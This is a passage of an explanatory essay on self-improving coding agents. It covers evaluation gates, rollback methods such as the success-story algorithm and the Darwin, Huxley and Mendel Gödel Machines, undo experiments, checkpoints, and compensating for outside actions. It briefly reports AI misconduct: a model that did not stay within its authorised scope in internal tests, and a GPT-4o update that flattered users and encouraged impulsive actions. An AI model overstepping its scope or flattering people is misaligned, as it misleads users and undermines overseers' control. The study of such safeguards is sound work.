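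With one language model, SEA solved 28 of 52 SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 24, and with another it solved 34, up from 29. These single runs don't show whether the gate works, because Sengupta left it out to save time. A simpler check in the same system, which tried a repair on recorded failures, is more informative. About half of the edits in one search had failed to apply, seemingly because the model had copied the plus and minus signs that mark changed lines. Removing the signs fixed none of the 34 failures on which the system tried it. In most cases, an earlier edit had already replaced the code that the new edit was meant to change.

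The Infinity Machine's gate uses simpler rules. A candidate may change at most 12 files, all of them in the genome. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, may not fall by more than 0.03 on either the visible or the hidden tasks, and its cost may not exceed 1.5 times the incumbent's. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the gate holds the candidate for human review, which is sensible because such a large jump could come from a flaw in the evaluator. The 0.03 margin allows for noise, but it also admits changes that have no effect or slightly lower the score, and these small losses can add up.

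So far, the agent has submitted only one change that it wrote for itself to this gate. The change was a playbook of lessons from earlier runs, and the gate rejected it because of its cost. Ganesan says that changes made by hand were decisive for several of the system's research results.

The Infinity Machine can also write an evaluator for a new problem. The kernel first tests the evaluator on cases with known answers, and a separate agent tries to fool it. In one of three trials, the evaluator passed these checks even though it gave better solutions lower scores. The checks had confirmed that it accepted valid solutions, but not that it ranked them correctly.

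### Doing without benchmark tests

If testing takes this many resources, a system might do better to skip it and make more changes. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, from November 2026, presents ELITE, a method that does this. In each round, ELITE implements seven changes separately, starting from the same version. It then inspects the code and combines the compatible changes into one new version. Automatic checks confirm that the new version runs and has the right interfaces, but ELITE never tries it on benchmark tasks.

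The researchers compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a version by how well its descendants perform. All three started from the same agent and used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives averages of three runs.

| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task evaluations during search | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
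| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

The two Gödel machines had used the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search, which probably inflates their scores on that benchmark. They hardly improved on the other two benchmarks, while ELITE gained 5 to 9 points.

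ELITE still needs its basic checks. Without them, its average over the three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. The checks can't detect a version that works but performs worse. When the researchers later scored every version from one run, they found that two of the five accepted updates had made the agent worse, although the final agent scored 86.7% on SWE-bench Pro. A variant of ELITE that used 30 benchmark tasks to choose the best of the seven versions, instead of combining them, averaged 74.6% in a single run, close to ELITE's 76.1%.

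In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), agents revised themselves by studying records of their earlier revisions, including failed edits and tool errors. With DeepSeek models, ten generations in two parallel lines cost $4.03. The final agents solved 73.0% and 71.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line problems, up from 65.2%. With more reasoning and higher limits, one of them reached 82.0%, matching OpenAI's Codex, the best of nine harnesses in a public comparison that used the same model. On SWE-bench Multilingual, however, one agent fell from 68.3% to 66.7%, while the other rose to 73.3%.

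Two searches that used benchmark results cost $7.90 and $8.59 and were no better overall. But they selected versions using only ten tasks. If an agent solves about 80% of its tasks, the standard error on ten tasks is about 13 percentage points, so the benchmark results were mostly noise. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about what a larger test could add.

Both methods started from fairly simple agents with many obvious flaws. When most proposals are good, a gate has few bad ones to stop, but the share of good proposals will probably fall as the obvious improvements run out. Coding benchmarks at the end of the search also wouldn't reveal the kind of decline in safety described earlier.

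Testing changes in batches is a possible compromise. If ten changes each add 2 points and their effects add up, the cautious formula requires about 450 paired tests to confirm the total gain of 20 points, compared with 45,000 for each change on its own. However, if a batch fails, the system has to work out which change was at fault, and a successful batch can still contain a few bad changes.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

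A new frontier model can be tested only after much of its training is complete, and the tests cover more than capability. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). It might well have passed if OpenAI had compared only capability scores. OpenAI had already paid for the training, but it shelved the model before the public depended on it. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

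## Returning to an earlier version after a failed change

A change can pass every test and still prove harmful after weeks of use. By then the system has often made more changes that build on it, so someone has to choose how far back to go, or there has to be a rule for it.

### The success-story algorithm

The success-story algorithm is an early rule for making this decision automatically. It keeps a change only if the system has earned reward faster since making it. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, describe a procedure that amounts to this:

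1. Before each change, the system saves the parts it is about to alter on a stack, a list from which it always takes the newest entry first. It also records the time and the total reward so far.
2. From time to time, the system runs a check. It calculates the average reward per unit of time since the latest change and compares this with the average since the change before that, or since the start if there is no earlier change.
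3. If the average since the latest change is higher, the check ends and all the remaining changes stay. Otherwise the system restores the saved parts, removes the entry from the stack and repeats the comparison for the next change down.

Suppose a system makes change 1 at time 40, when it has earned a total of 30 units of reward. It makes change 2 at time 80, when its total is 80, and runs a check at time 100, when its total is 100.

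| Counting from | Reward earned | Time passed | Reward per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Change 1 | 70 | 60 | 1.17 |
| Change 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |

The rate since change 2 is lower than the rate since change 1, so the system undoes change 2. The rate since change 1 is higher than the rate since the start, so change 1 stays. The system earned 1.25 per unit of time between the two changes, so change 2 seems to have lowered the rate.

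If R(t) is the total reward up to time t, and the surviving changes happened at times t1, t2 and so on, every check leaves the system in a state where

R(t) ÷ t < (R(t) − R(t1)) ÷ (t − t1) < (R(t) − R(t2)) ÷ (t − t2) < …

Each of these rates covers everything that has happened since a change, including the effects of later changes. The system can therefore keep a change that brings no reward by itself if it makes later changes better before the next check. The time spent on learning and testing counts too, so a change that makes the system test its ideas for longer has to increase the reward enough to make up for the extra time.

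The same feature can make the system undo a good change because of a bad one that followed it. Suppose change 2 stops all reward and the next check comes only at time 120, with the total reward still at 80. The average reward rate is then 0.67 since the start, 0.63 since change 1 and zero since change 2, so the system undoes both changes, although change 1 had raised the rate from 0.75 to 1.25. A check at time 100 would have undone only change 2.

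### What the early experiments found

In one experiment, a simulated agent had to find goals in a maze, starting with four and working up to seven. It searched for short programs that led to the goals. After each success, it made that program's instructions more likely to appear in later searches.

This kind of learning can narrow the search too much. After finding the fifth goal, the agent had trouble finding the sixth because its search favoured programs too similar to the last solution. When too little new reward came, the success-story algorithm undid some of the changes, and the agent found the sixth goal sooner. The table gives the total number of steps in the maze during the experiment.

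| | Learning carried over to the next set of goals | Learning erased when the goals changed |
|---|---|---|
| Without undoing changes | 1.82 million | 1.67 million |
| With the success-story algorithm | 0.87 million | 1.05 million |

Without the algorithm, the agent did slightly better when it forgot everything it had learned from the previous goals. With the algorithm, it did better when it kept what it had learned, because it could drop the parts that no longer helped. It kept only about 6% of its changes in that case.

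Schmidhuber and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for each version, so these totals show each method at its best. The learning rate mattered less with the algorithm, because the agent using it found all the goals at every rate they tried. The agent that carried its learning over without undoing anything did well only at low rates.

Another experiment came closer to recursive self-improvement. The system chose its instructions at random, and one of those instructions changed the probabilities of choosing each one. The system could therefore alter how often, and in what way, it altered itself. Another instruction postponed the next check, which gave a change more time to produce a benefit.

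The system practised on gradually harder formulas and learned to calculate (x + y − z)^8 after about 100 million trials. Random search would have needed about 10^17. The system made around 500,000 changes to itself, but only about 200 remained at the end. It was not compared with a system that never undid its changes, so it's unclear how much of the success came from the undo rule and how much from the well-chosen order of the tasks.

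### When the environment changes

The success-story algorithm compares the present with the past, so a change in the environment can look like an effect of the system's own changes. In the first example, the tasks might have become harder at time 80, in which case the rate would have fallen and the system would have undone change 2 even if it was helping. If the tasks had become easier, the system would have kept a useless change.

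Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes little sense where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does. They designed it for a learner with a single life, which can observe only once how well each change works in the long run.

Software allows a better comparison because an operator can run two versions at once. If a company keeps 5% of its users on the old version, both versions encounter the same changes in the outside world, so any difference between them is more likely to come from the update. However, those users have to wait for improvements.

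### Undoing changes to code

Programmers usually return to earlier code with version control, software such as Git that records every change to a set of files. Automated research loops such as autoresearch use it too. An agent edits the code, runs a test, and saves the new version if the score has gone up. If not, it restores the last saved version, which takes a fraction of a second.

Git can also reverse an old change and keep the later ones, which the success-story algorithm can't do. This works well when the changes are independent. But if an agent added a search tool in March and wrote a prompt in April with an instruction to use it, removing only the tool leaves the prompt referring to a tool that no longer exists.

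The version history can also be used to find the change that caused a fault. If the agent worked properly 1,000 changes ago and fails now, a program can test the version halfway between and keep halving the remaining range, which identifies the harmful change in about ten tests. This method assumes that the fault has been present ever since that change, and it needs a reliable test. If each test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%.

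### Checkpoints and restarts during training

Training changes every weight in a model at nearly every step, so recording individual edits isn't practical. Laboratories save complete checkpoints at intervals instead.

A checkpoint used to resume training must contain more than the weights. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, usually keeps running averages of recent adjustments for each weight and uses them to set the size of the next one. Without these averages, adjustments can be too large or too small until the optimiser has rebuilt the averages. The checkpoint must also contain the position in the training data, the current learning rate and the state of the random-number generator.

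The 16-bit weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes. In a common setup, the optimiser's two averages and a more precise copy of the weights add 840 gigabytes.

Engineers sometimes go back to a checkpoint because of a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's errors. PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that Google described in a 2022 report, had about 20 of these spikes during training. Each time, the engineers went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike didn't happen again.

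The jump seems to have come from the combination of certain data with a certain state of the weights, rather than from bad data alone, because it did not recur when the engineers trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint. Returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the training slightly from there was therefore enough to avoid it.

Large training runs no longer always need such restarts. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, without any rollbacks, and Moonshot AI reported no loss spikes during the pretraining of Kimi K2 in 2025.

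A sudden spike is easier to deal with because engineers can see it within minutes. If a new training recipe slowly makes a model worse at something that nobody is measuring, the recent checkpoints will all contain the damage. The laboratory then has to return to a much older checkpoint and loses all the training since then.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were using at the time. People rather than the model itself had made the change, but the case shows how a harmful update can pass its tests and what it takes to reverse one in a widely used product.

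The update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but the company didn't publish an experiment that separated the causes.

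The update then went through several kinds of review:

- Automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Hands-on testing by experts didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Some testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its changed tone and style.
- None of the tests that decide on a release measured sycophancy.

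OpenAI released the update because the numbers were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Free users had it back by Tuesday and paying users were due to follow later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

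It therefore took about three days to recognise the problem and one day to restore the old model. A test for sycophancy would have helped more than a faster rollback. The quick change to the prompt also helped, because a partial repair that takes minutes can limit the harm during the full rollback.

An automatic undo rule might not have helped. If the reward had been the share of thumbs-up ratings, the success-story algorithm would probably have kept the update, since early users liked it. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the measured results look good.

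### Why the best version can be a dead end

A system that always returns to its highest-scoring version after a failed change can miss improvements that take two steps, where the first step makes things worse.

Suppose an agent edits files by rewriting them in full and solves 50% of its tasks. It adds a tool that edits single lines, but its prompt doesn't explain the tool, so the agent misuses it and the score falls to 46%. With a prompt that explained the tool, the score would be 58%. A system that always returns to the best version discards the tool and never tries the two changes together. Changing the prompt first wouldn't help either, because the prompt would explain a tool the agent doesn't have.

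The highest score can also be due to luck, as the last section showed. A system that keeps returning to a version that scored high by luck will reject many candidates that are better.

A system can avoid both problems by keeping many versions and sometimes building on one that isn't the best.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every working version of a coding agent in an archive. The agent's improvements to itself include tools for viewing and editing parts of a file, and a routine that attempts a task several times and has a language model choose between the attempts. The agent can't change the rules for running the archive or for choosing which archived versions to modify next.

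The system chooses a parent, the version that will make the next change to its own code, at random with these weights:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n)

The score is the share of test tasks that the agent solved, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first part favours agents with high scores. The second favours agents that haven't produced many working children yet. For example, with three agents in the archive, the chances would be:

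| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 17% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 48% |
| C | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 35% |

Agent B is the most likely parent, although C has a higher score. Even A has a fair chance, and any agent without a perfect score can be chosen at any time.

On SWE-bench, each new agent starts with 10 tasks, mainly to check whether it can still edit code. If it passes, it gets 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so stopping after 10 saved roughly $290 per agent.

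Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three simpler ones, letting each make 80 attempts to change itself. The table gives the best scores on the tasks used in the search.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always builds on the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Archive, but the starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
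| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |

A system that never used scores to decide whether to return to an earlier version barely improved. Returning to the best version produced most of the gain, and being able to return to any earlier version produced the rest.

There is good evidence that returning to an earlier version helps. In He's simulation, where changes were as likely to hurt as to help, 90% of the SWE-bench runs without an archive reached a best score between 23% and 27%. With the archive, the range was 37% to 65%. The simulation therefore reproduces the large gap between the two systems through selection alone.

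The advantage over always returning to the best version is less certain. On SWE-bench, 39.7% and 50.0% both fall within the range that He found for a single system, so the difference between two single runs could be luck. The Polyglot result is more convincing. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The system that always returned to the best version scored well below that, at 30.0%, but it seems to have been run only once.

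The family tree of the best SWE-bench agent also fits the argument for keeping weaker versions. Its ancestors at attempts 4 and 56 scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that returned to the best version would have abandoned that line. Some of those drops may have been measurement noise, in which case the archive was still useful because it kept good versions that had scored low by chance.

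The scores on the search tasks are somewhat too high. The best agent solved 38.0% of tasks in the sample but only 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, which is still more than twice the starting agent's 14.2%.

One SWE-bench run of the full system took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. The runs without an archive or without self-editing cost about $10,000 each, so the systems had the same number of attempts but different budgets. With another $12,000, the cheaper systems could have made many more attempts, although the one that always built on its latest version showed little sign of making progress.

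Costs have since fallen much lower. A search with the Darwin Gödel Machine cost $45 in the November 2026 comparison described in the last section, which used a cheaper model and a different set of tasks.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

An agent's own score measures how well it solves tasks, but the system needs a parent that leads to better agents, and a high-scoring agent may not be one. Its score might come from a prompt tuned to the test tasks, while its code is so tangled that every further change breaks something.

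Wenyi Wang and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with the Huxley-Gödel Machine. It judges an agent by its clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, describe how it chooses the next parent:

1. For each agent, add up all the tasks solved and all the tasks failed within its clade.
2. Draw a random number from a bell-like curve between 0 and 1, called a beta distribution. The curve is centred close to the clade's success rate and gets narrower as the number of tests grows.
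3. Choose the agent with the highest number.

Agents with few tests have wide curves, so they sometimes draw a high number and get a chance to show what they can do.

Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solved 10 of 40, while agent B solved 4 of 10 and its descendants solved 24 of 40. In the simplest version of the rule, A would win the draw about 80% of the time if only the agents' own tests counted. Including the descendants' tests brings the totals to 16 of 50 for A and 28 of 50 for B, and B would win about 99% of the time.

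The success-story algorithm also evaluates a change by everything that followed it, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine has many branches at once. It can compare them on the same tasks, so a bad result in one branch doesn't require abandoning the others.

The system also spends its tests more flexibly. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new agent a fixed set of tasks, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine decides after every single task whether to run another test or create a new agent. It creates one when

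(number of tests so far)^α ≥ number of agents

where α is a setting between 0 and 1. If α is 0.6, then 100 tests are enough for about 15 agents, and 200 tests for about 24. For each test, the system picks an agent with the same kind of random draw, this time based only on the agent's own results, so it doesn't waste many tests on agents that keep failing.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) mentions a theorem from the original work showing that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true long-run value of each clade could reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine without any proofs. A real system can only estimate this value, and the estimate is least reliable for new agents because they have no descendants yet.

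In the November 2026 comparison, the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine in little more than a third of the time, so its better choice of parents and tests mainly saved time.

### Learning from other branches

The Darwin and Huxley machines use the archive mainly to decide which version to change next. The change itself is usually based on one failed task. The Mendel Gödel Machine, published in August 2026, keeps the Huxley machine's rules for choosing parents but also uses the records in the archive to guide the changes. It has three ways to make one:

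- Clonal mutation is the older method, in which the agent studies one of its failures.
- Reaction-norm mutation has the agent compare its own work on two different tasks, so that it can tell a recurring weakness from a one-off mistake.
- Cross-lineage hybridisation compares two agents from different branches on the same task. If one succeeded, the other tries to work out what it did differently and builds a similar feature into its own code.

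Hybridisation lets the system recover an ability that one branch has lost, without returning to an earlier version. The agent on that branch doesn't copy the other agent's code, which might not fit its own. The comparisons between agents use existing records, so they need no extra tests. The system is more likely to choose test tasks that some agent has already failed, so that different agents have tasks in common.

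Liu and colleagues gave the Huxley and Mendel machines the same starting agent, the same model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) and 200 tests each. Each machine created 24 new agents during its 200 tests. Liu's team then tried the agents from the Polyglot search on two other benchmarks.

| Search tasks | Test tasks | Starting agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
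| Polyglot | Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The two methods took about the same time, 93 and 96 hours on SWE-bench Verified, and 44 and 40 hours on Polyglot. The improvements also worked with other models. When the researchers put DeepSeek-V4-Pro into the agents from the SWE-bench search, the starting agent solved 45.0% of the tasks, the Huxley agent 70.0% and the Mendel agent 75.0%.

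Some of these differences are small. The 5-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is only three tasks out of 60. The Polyglot lead is about nine tasks, and the Mendel agent did about as well on the full benchmark of 225 tasks, so its performance isn't limited to the sample. But a different run could have produced a better or worse agent, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could run few repetitions.

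Removing reaction-norm mutation lowered the Polyglot score from 93.2% to 79.7%, and removing hybridisation instead lowered it to 74.6%. The version without hybridisation still used reaction-norm mutation, yet it scored below the Huxley machine, which uses neither method and reached 77.9%. Either reaction-norm mutation does harm on its own, which seems unlikely, or results vary by at least a few points from run to run.

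The comparisons between agents may also solve a problem described earlier. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, He found no sign that changes fixed the failures that had prompted them more often than other failures. If agents often misread a single failure, a second example should help them find the real cause. Liu and colleagues' simulations support only part of this idea. In them, the Mendel machine improves faster than the Huxley machine only if comparisons make a successful repair more likely. The higher benchmark scores suggest that the comparisons help, but nobody has repeated He's test on the Mendel machine.

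An archive also makes it harder to get rid of a hidden flaw. Liu and colleagues warn that a harmful edit can persist in an agent's later descendants. If an agent with 20 descendants turns out to have a security hole, the descendants may have it too, so deleting that one agent isn't enough. The safe response is to discard the whole branch and start again from a version that came before it, but this also loses the branch's improvements. Hybridisation could in principle transfer the useful features to a clean branch, but it could also transfer the flaw.

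## What a rollback fails to restore

Discarding a flawed agent and all its descendants removes their code from the archive, but it doesn't recall the emails they sent or the training data they wrote for other models. Even inside the system, undoing one change can be hard, because the change may have destroyed the information needed to undo it.

### Recording the old state

Suppose an agent raises a time limit in its harness from 30 seconds to 60. The new state doesn't include the old value. Setting the limit to 30 would undo the change on this copy of the harness, but not on a copy that started at 45. On a copy that had no time limit, undoing the change means deleting the setting. The system therefore has to record the old value, or the fact that there wasn't one, before it makes the change.

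The order in which a system undoes changes also matters. Suppose a later change raises the limit from 60 to 90, and the system records 60 as the old value. To remove both changes, the system restores 60 and then 30. If it undid the older change first, it would restore 30 and then 60, leaving the limit at 60 instead of 30. The success-story algorithm avoids this by always undoing the newest change first.

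Sometimes the order of components is part of the state that a rollback must restore. A harness may pass each message through a chain of small programs, called middleware. If one program removes passwords and the next writes messages to a log, a rollback that restores the two programs in the wrong order will leave passwords in the log.

### How EvoUndo defines a recoverable change

Few published agents offer rollback. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in 27 of the 435 works it examined.

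Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, tested whether a language model can write the undo for its own changes. Each proposal contains the change m, a program w that records the relevant old state, a program u that undoes the change, and a list of the parts of the harness that the change affects. If the harness starts in state s, then

restored state = u(m(s), w(s), r)

Here r is a receipt for anything the change creates, such as a network connection, which the system can't record in advance because it doesn't exist yet.

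A change is recoverable if some pair of programs w and u meets this condition:

probability that the restored state is equivalent to s, and that the list is complete ≥ 85%

The probability covers a range of starting states, many of them different from the one in which the model wrote the change. Some lack a setting or already have a tool with the same name, and others contain unfamiliar middleware or deeply nested folders. To allow for chance, the test was stricter than 85%, requiring the undo to work in all 10 states used for feedback and in at least 19 of 20 in each of two hidden groups.

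Equivalence ignores details such as timestamps, but the order of middleware must match, and everything outside the list of effects must be exactly as before. The system also checks the list independently by comparing the harness before and after the change and logging what the change does as it runs. If it finds an effect that isn't on the list, it rejects the proposal. In a separate trial, this check flagged all 300 deliberately incomplete lists and none of the 300 complete ones.

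### Why most undo programs failed on middleware

Sah and colleagues set 600 tasks, with one attempt at each. They counted a change as improving capability if it did what the task required, such as adding a working tool, which is a much weaker test than requiring a higher benchmark score. By this measure 478 changes worked, but 197 of those failed the recovery check.

| What the task changed | Changes that worked | Of these, recoverable at once |
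|---|---|---|
| Settings | 96 | 96 |
| Tools | 85 | 38 |
| Middleware | 76 | 1 |
| Event listeners (code that runs when something happens) | 100 | 91 |
| Files and connections | 61 | 26 |
| Several parts at once | 60 | 29 |

The model, gpt-oss-120b, then had up to four attempts to repair each failed undo, using feedback from the check. With one kind of feedback, it had repaired 114 of 120 undo programs that the researchers had broken on purpose. It repaired none of the 197 natural failures with any of the four kinds of feedback, but repaired six when it started again without feedback.

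In most of these cases the model couldn't have succeeded, because its recovery language, the set of commands it could use, was too limited. The basic language had commands for settings, prompts, tools and request routing, but none for restoring middleware order, a file's old contents, an event listener or a connection.

To find out how many failures could be repaired, the researchers wrote a reference procedure that uses no language model. It records the old value at each step of a change, then undoes the steps in reverse order. It recovered 48 of the 197 changes with the basic language and 191 with an extended language. The other six failed because of flaws in the procedure, such as confusing a tool's name with its ID.

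Sah and colleagues use these results to separate two causes of failure. For 143 changes, the basic language couldn't express the undo. For the other 48, it could, but the model didn't know exactly which parts of the state were still wrong. The table shows how many failures gpt-oss-120b repaired with each combination of feedback and language.

| Feedback | Language | Basic language sufficient (48) | Extended language needed (143) |
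|---|---|---|---|
| General | Basic | 0 | 0 |
| Exact | Basic | 38 | 0 |
| General | Extended | 38 | 142 |
| Exact | Extended | 34 | 133 |

There is very strong evidence that the limited language was a cause. The evidence for missing detail is less clear, because the extended language also repaired 38 of the 48 changes without exact feedback. Once the language was rich enough, exact feedback did slight harm, though not with a second model, Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen was also much worse at using the extended language. With general feedback, it repaired 18 of a subset of 48 changes that needed that language, compared with 47 for gpt-oss-120b.

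Checking an undo program reliably also requires many starting states. On 300 new tasks, a check with two states accepted 179 undo programs, 30 of which later failed a test on 100 hidden states. A check with 20 states accepted 105, all of which passed the later test, but it rejected 47 others that would have passed.

*EvoUndo* is a preprint, and its harness is a simulation whose state takes up about a kilobyte. The simulation excludes outside services and programs that the harness doesn't manage. *EvoUndo* also kept each change fixed while the model repaired the undo, so the results don't show whether a model could choose changes that are easier to undo.

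### Full snapshots and selective undo

A system that saves its whole state can undo a change by restoring an earlier snapshot, without a special undo program. But this also removes every good change made since the snapshot. Suppose a bad change lowers the system's score by 4 points, and 20 later changes each raise it by half a point. Restoring the snapshot from before the bad change regains 4 points but loses 10.

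Selective undo removes only the bad change. Sah and colleagues compared three methods on the 300 new tasks. Each method had to undo one change and keep a later one.

| Method | Success when the later change affected another part | Success when it affected the same part | Average storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full snapshot | 0% | 0% | 1,165 bytes |
| Saved copy of the affected parts | 100% | 53% | 178 bytes |
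| Undo program written by the model | 81% | 44% | 394 bytes |

Restoring the full snapshot was certain to fail, because it always erases the later change. Saving the affected parts worked better than the model's undo programs, and no task succeeded only with an undo program. It also took less compute, since writing an undo program took two to three model calls per task. Undo programs might still be useful where the system can't save and restore the old state directly, as with a live connection, but the experiment didn't test this.

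Both selective methods had trouble when the two changes affected the same part. Suppose the middleware chain is A, B. The bad change puts X at the front, and a later change adds C at the end, making X, A, B, C. Restoring the saved chain A, B removes C as well as X. To remove only X, the system needs a record of what the bad change did as well as the saved chain.

A real agent's state is far bigger than a kilobyte, so frequent full snapshots take a lot of time and storage. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that tries to save only the changes since the last snapshot, both in files and in the memory of running programs, which have to match. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), two widely used coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, reset files with Git but don't restore running programs. A server that started before the rollback could therefore keep running code that is no longer in the files.

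### Later changes that relied on the bad one

Selective undo can work as intended and still make the system worse. Suppose a bad change makes an agent's answers far too long, and a later change tells the agent to leave out explanations. The gate accepts the later change because it improves the agent while the first change is in place. When an operator undoes only the first change, the answers become too short to be useful.

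If a selective undo removes an earlier change but keeps a later one, the test results for the later change came from a version that no longer exists. The undo can create a combination that nobody has run, so it makes sense to test the result like any other candidate. A full snapshot avoids this problem because it restores a combination that the system has already used.

### Costs the system can't recover and records it should keep

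Wu and colleagues point out that restoring a checkpoint doesn't bring back the resources already spent or the opportunities the system would have had on a different path. If a team spends $10,000 a day on trials and discovers a bad change three weeks after making it, a rollback recovers none of the $210,000. Some of those trials may still be useful, but only if their results didn't depend on the fault.

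The system also shouldn't restore everything, because an agent that loses the record of why a change failed may propose the same change again. But *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes how an agent that keeps all its notes may rely on some that are no longer true. For example, after the system rolls back a package installation, the note "this package breaks the file parser" is still correct, but "the package is installed" is now false.

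A rollback also should not reset the Statistical Gödel Machine's lifetime error budget. If the count of tests restarted from zero, useless candidates would get new chances to pass by luck.

### Data from the bad version

A bad version can affect its successors through data it has written. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. OpenAI trained its models to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward for this style unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

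The habit also spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI says that training carried it over, and that the models' own outputs then reinforced it when they were used as training data. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and later removed the reward and filtered the data. But it had already started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI then added an instruction to the prompt of its coding agent, Codex, to suppress the habit.

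OpenAI found many examples with goblins in the data used to train GPT-5.5, though it didn't run an experiment that isolated the effect of the reused data. A more harmful habit could spread in the same way. Removing the source doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The surest remedy is to return to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the contaminated data and train again without that data.

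An agent's memory has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The agent turns records of its work into summaries, stored results and reusable procedures, which can remain in use after someone deletes or corrects the original record. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing memory systems and found that between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items were still available afterwards.

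Their own method first withdraws everything that depends on the bad record, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining information. This left no affected items in use, but it restored only 5% to 45% of the items it might have been able to rebuild, depending on the test. The first result follows from the method's design and requires a complete record of which items came from which. *MemTX* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in a similar system, which can't repair an item if nobody recorded where it came from.

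### Actions on outside systems

A rollback has no effect on systems the agent doesn't control. If an agent has ordered a product, restoring its harness leaves the order in place. A common approach is to divide a long job into small steps and pair each with an action that compensates for it, such as cancelling an order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces this idea to database research, where such a sequence is called a saga. When a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the earlier steps, usually in reverse order.

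Compensation may restore only part of what was lost. A refund returns the money but not the overdraft fee that the payment caused, and nobody can unsend an email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes sorting actions in advance by how fully the system can compensate for them, and requiring explicit permission for those it can't compensate for at all.

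Restoring an agent can also cause new harm, because the agent may repeat what it has already done. An outside service can often detect an exact repeat of a request, but *ACRFence* (2026) reports that restored agents write their requests differently, so the service may treat a repeated request as new.

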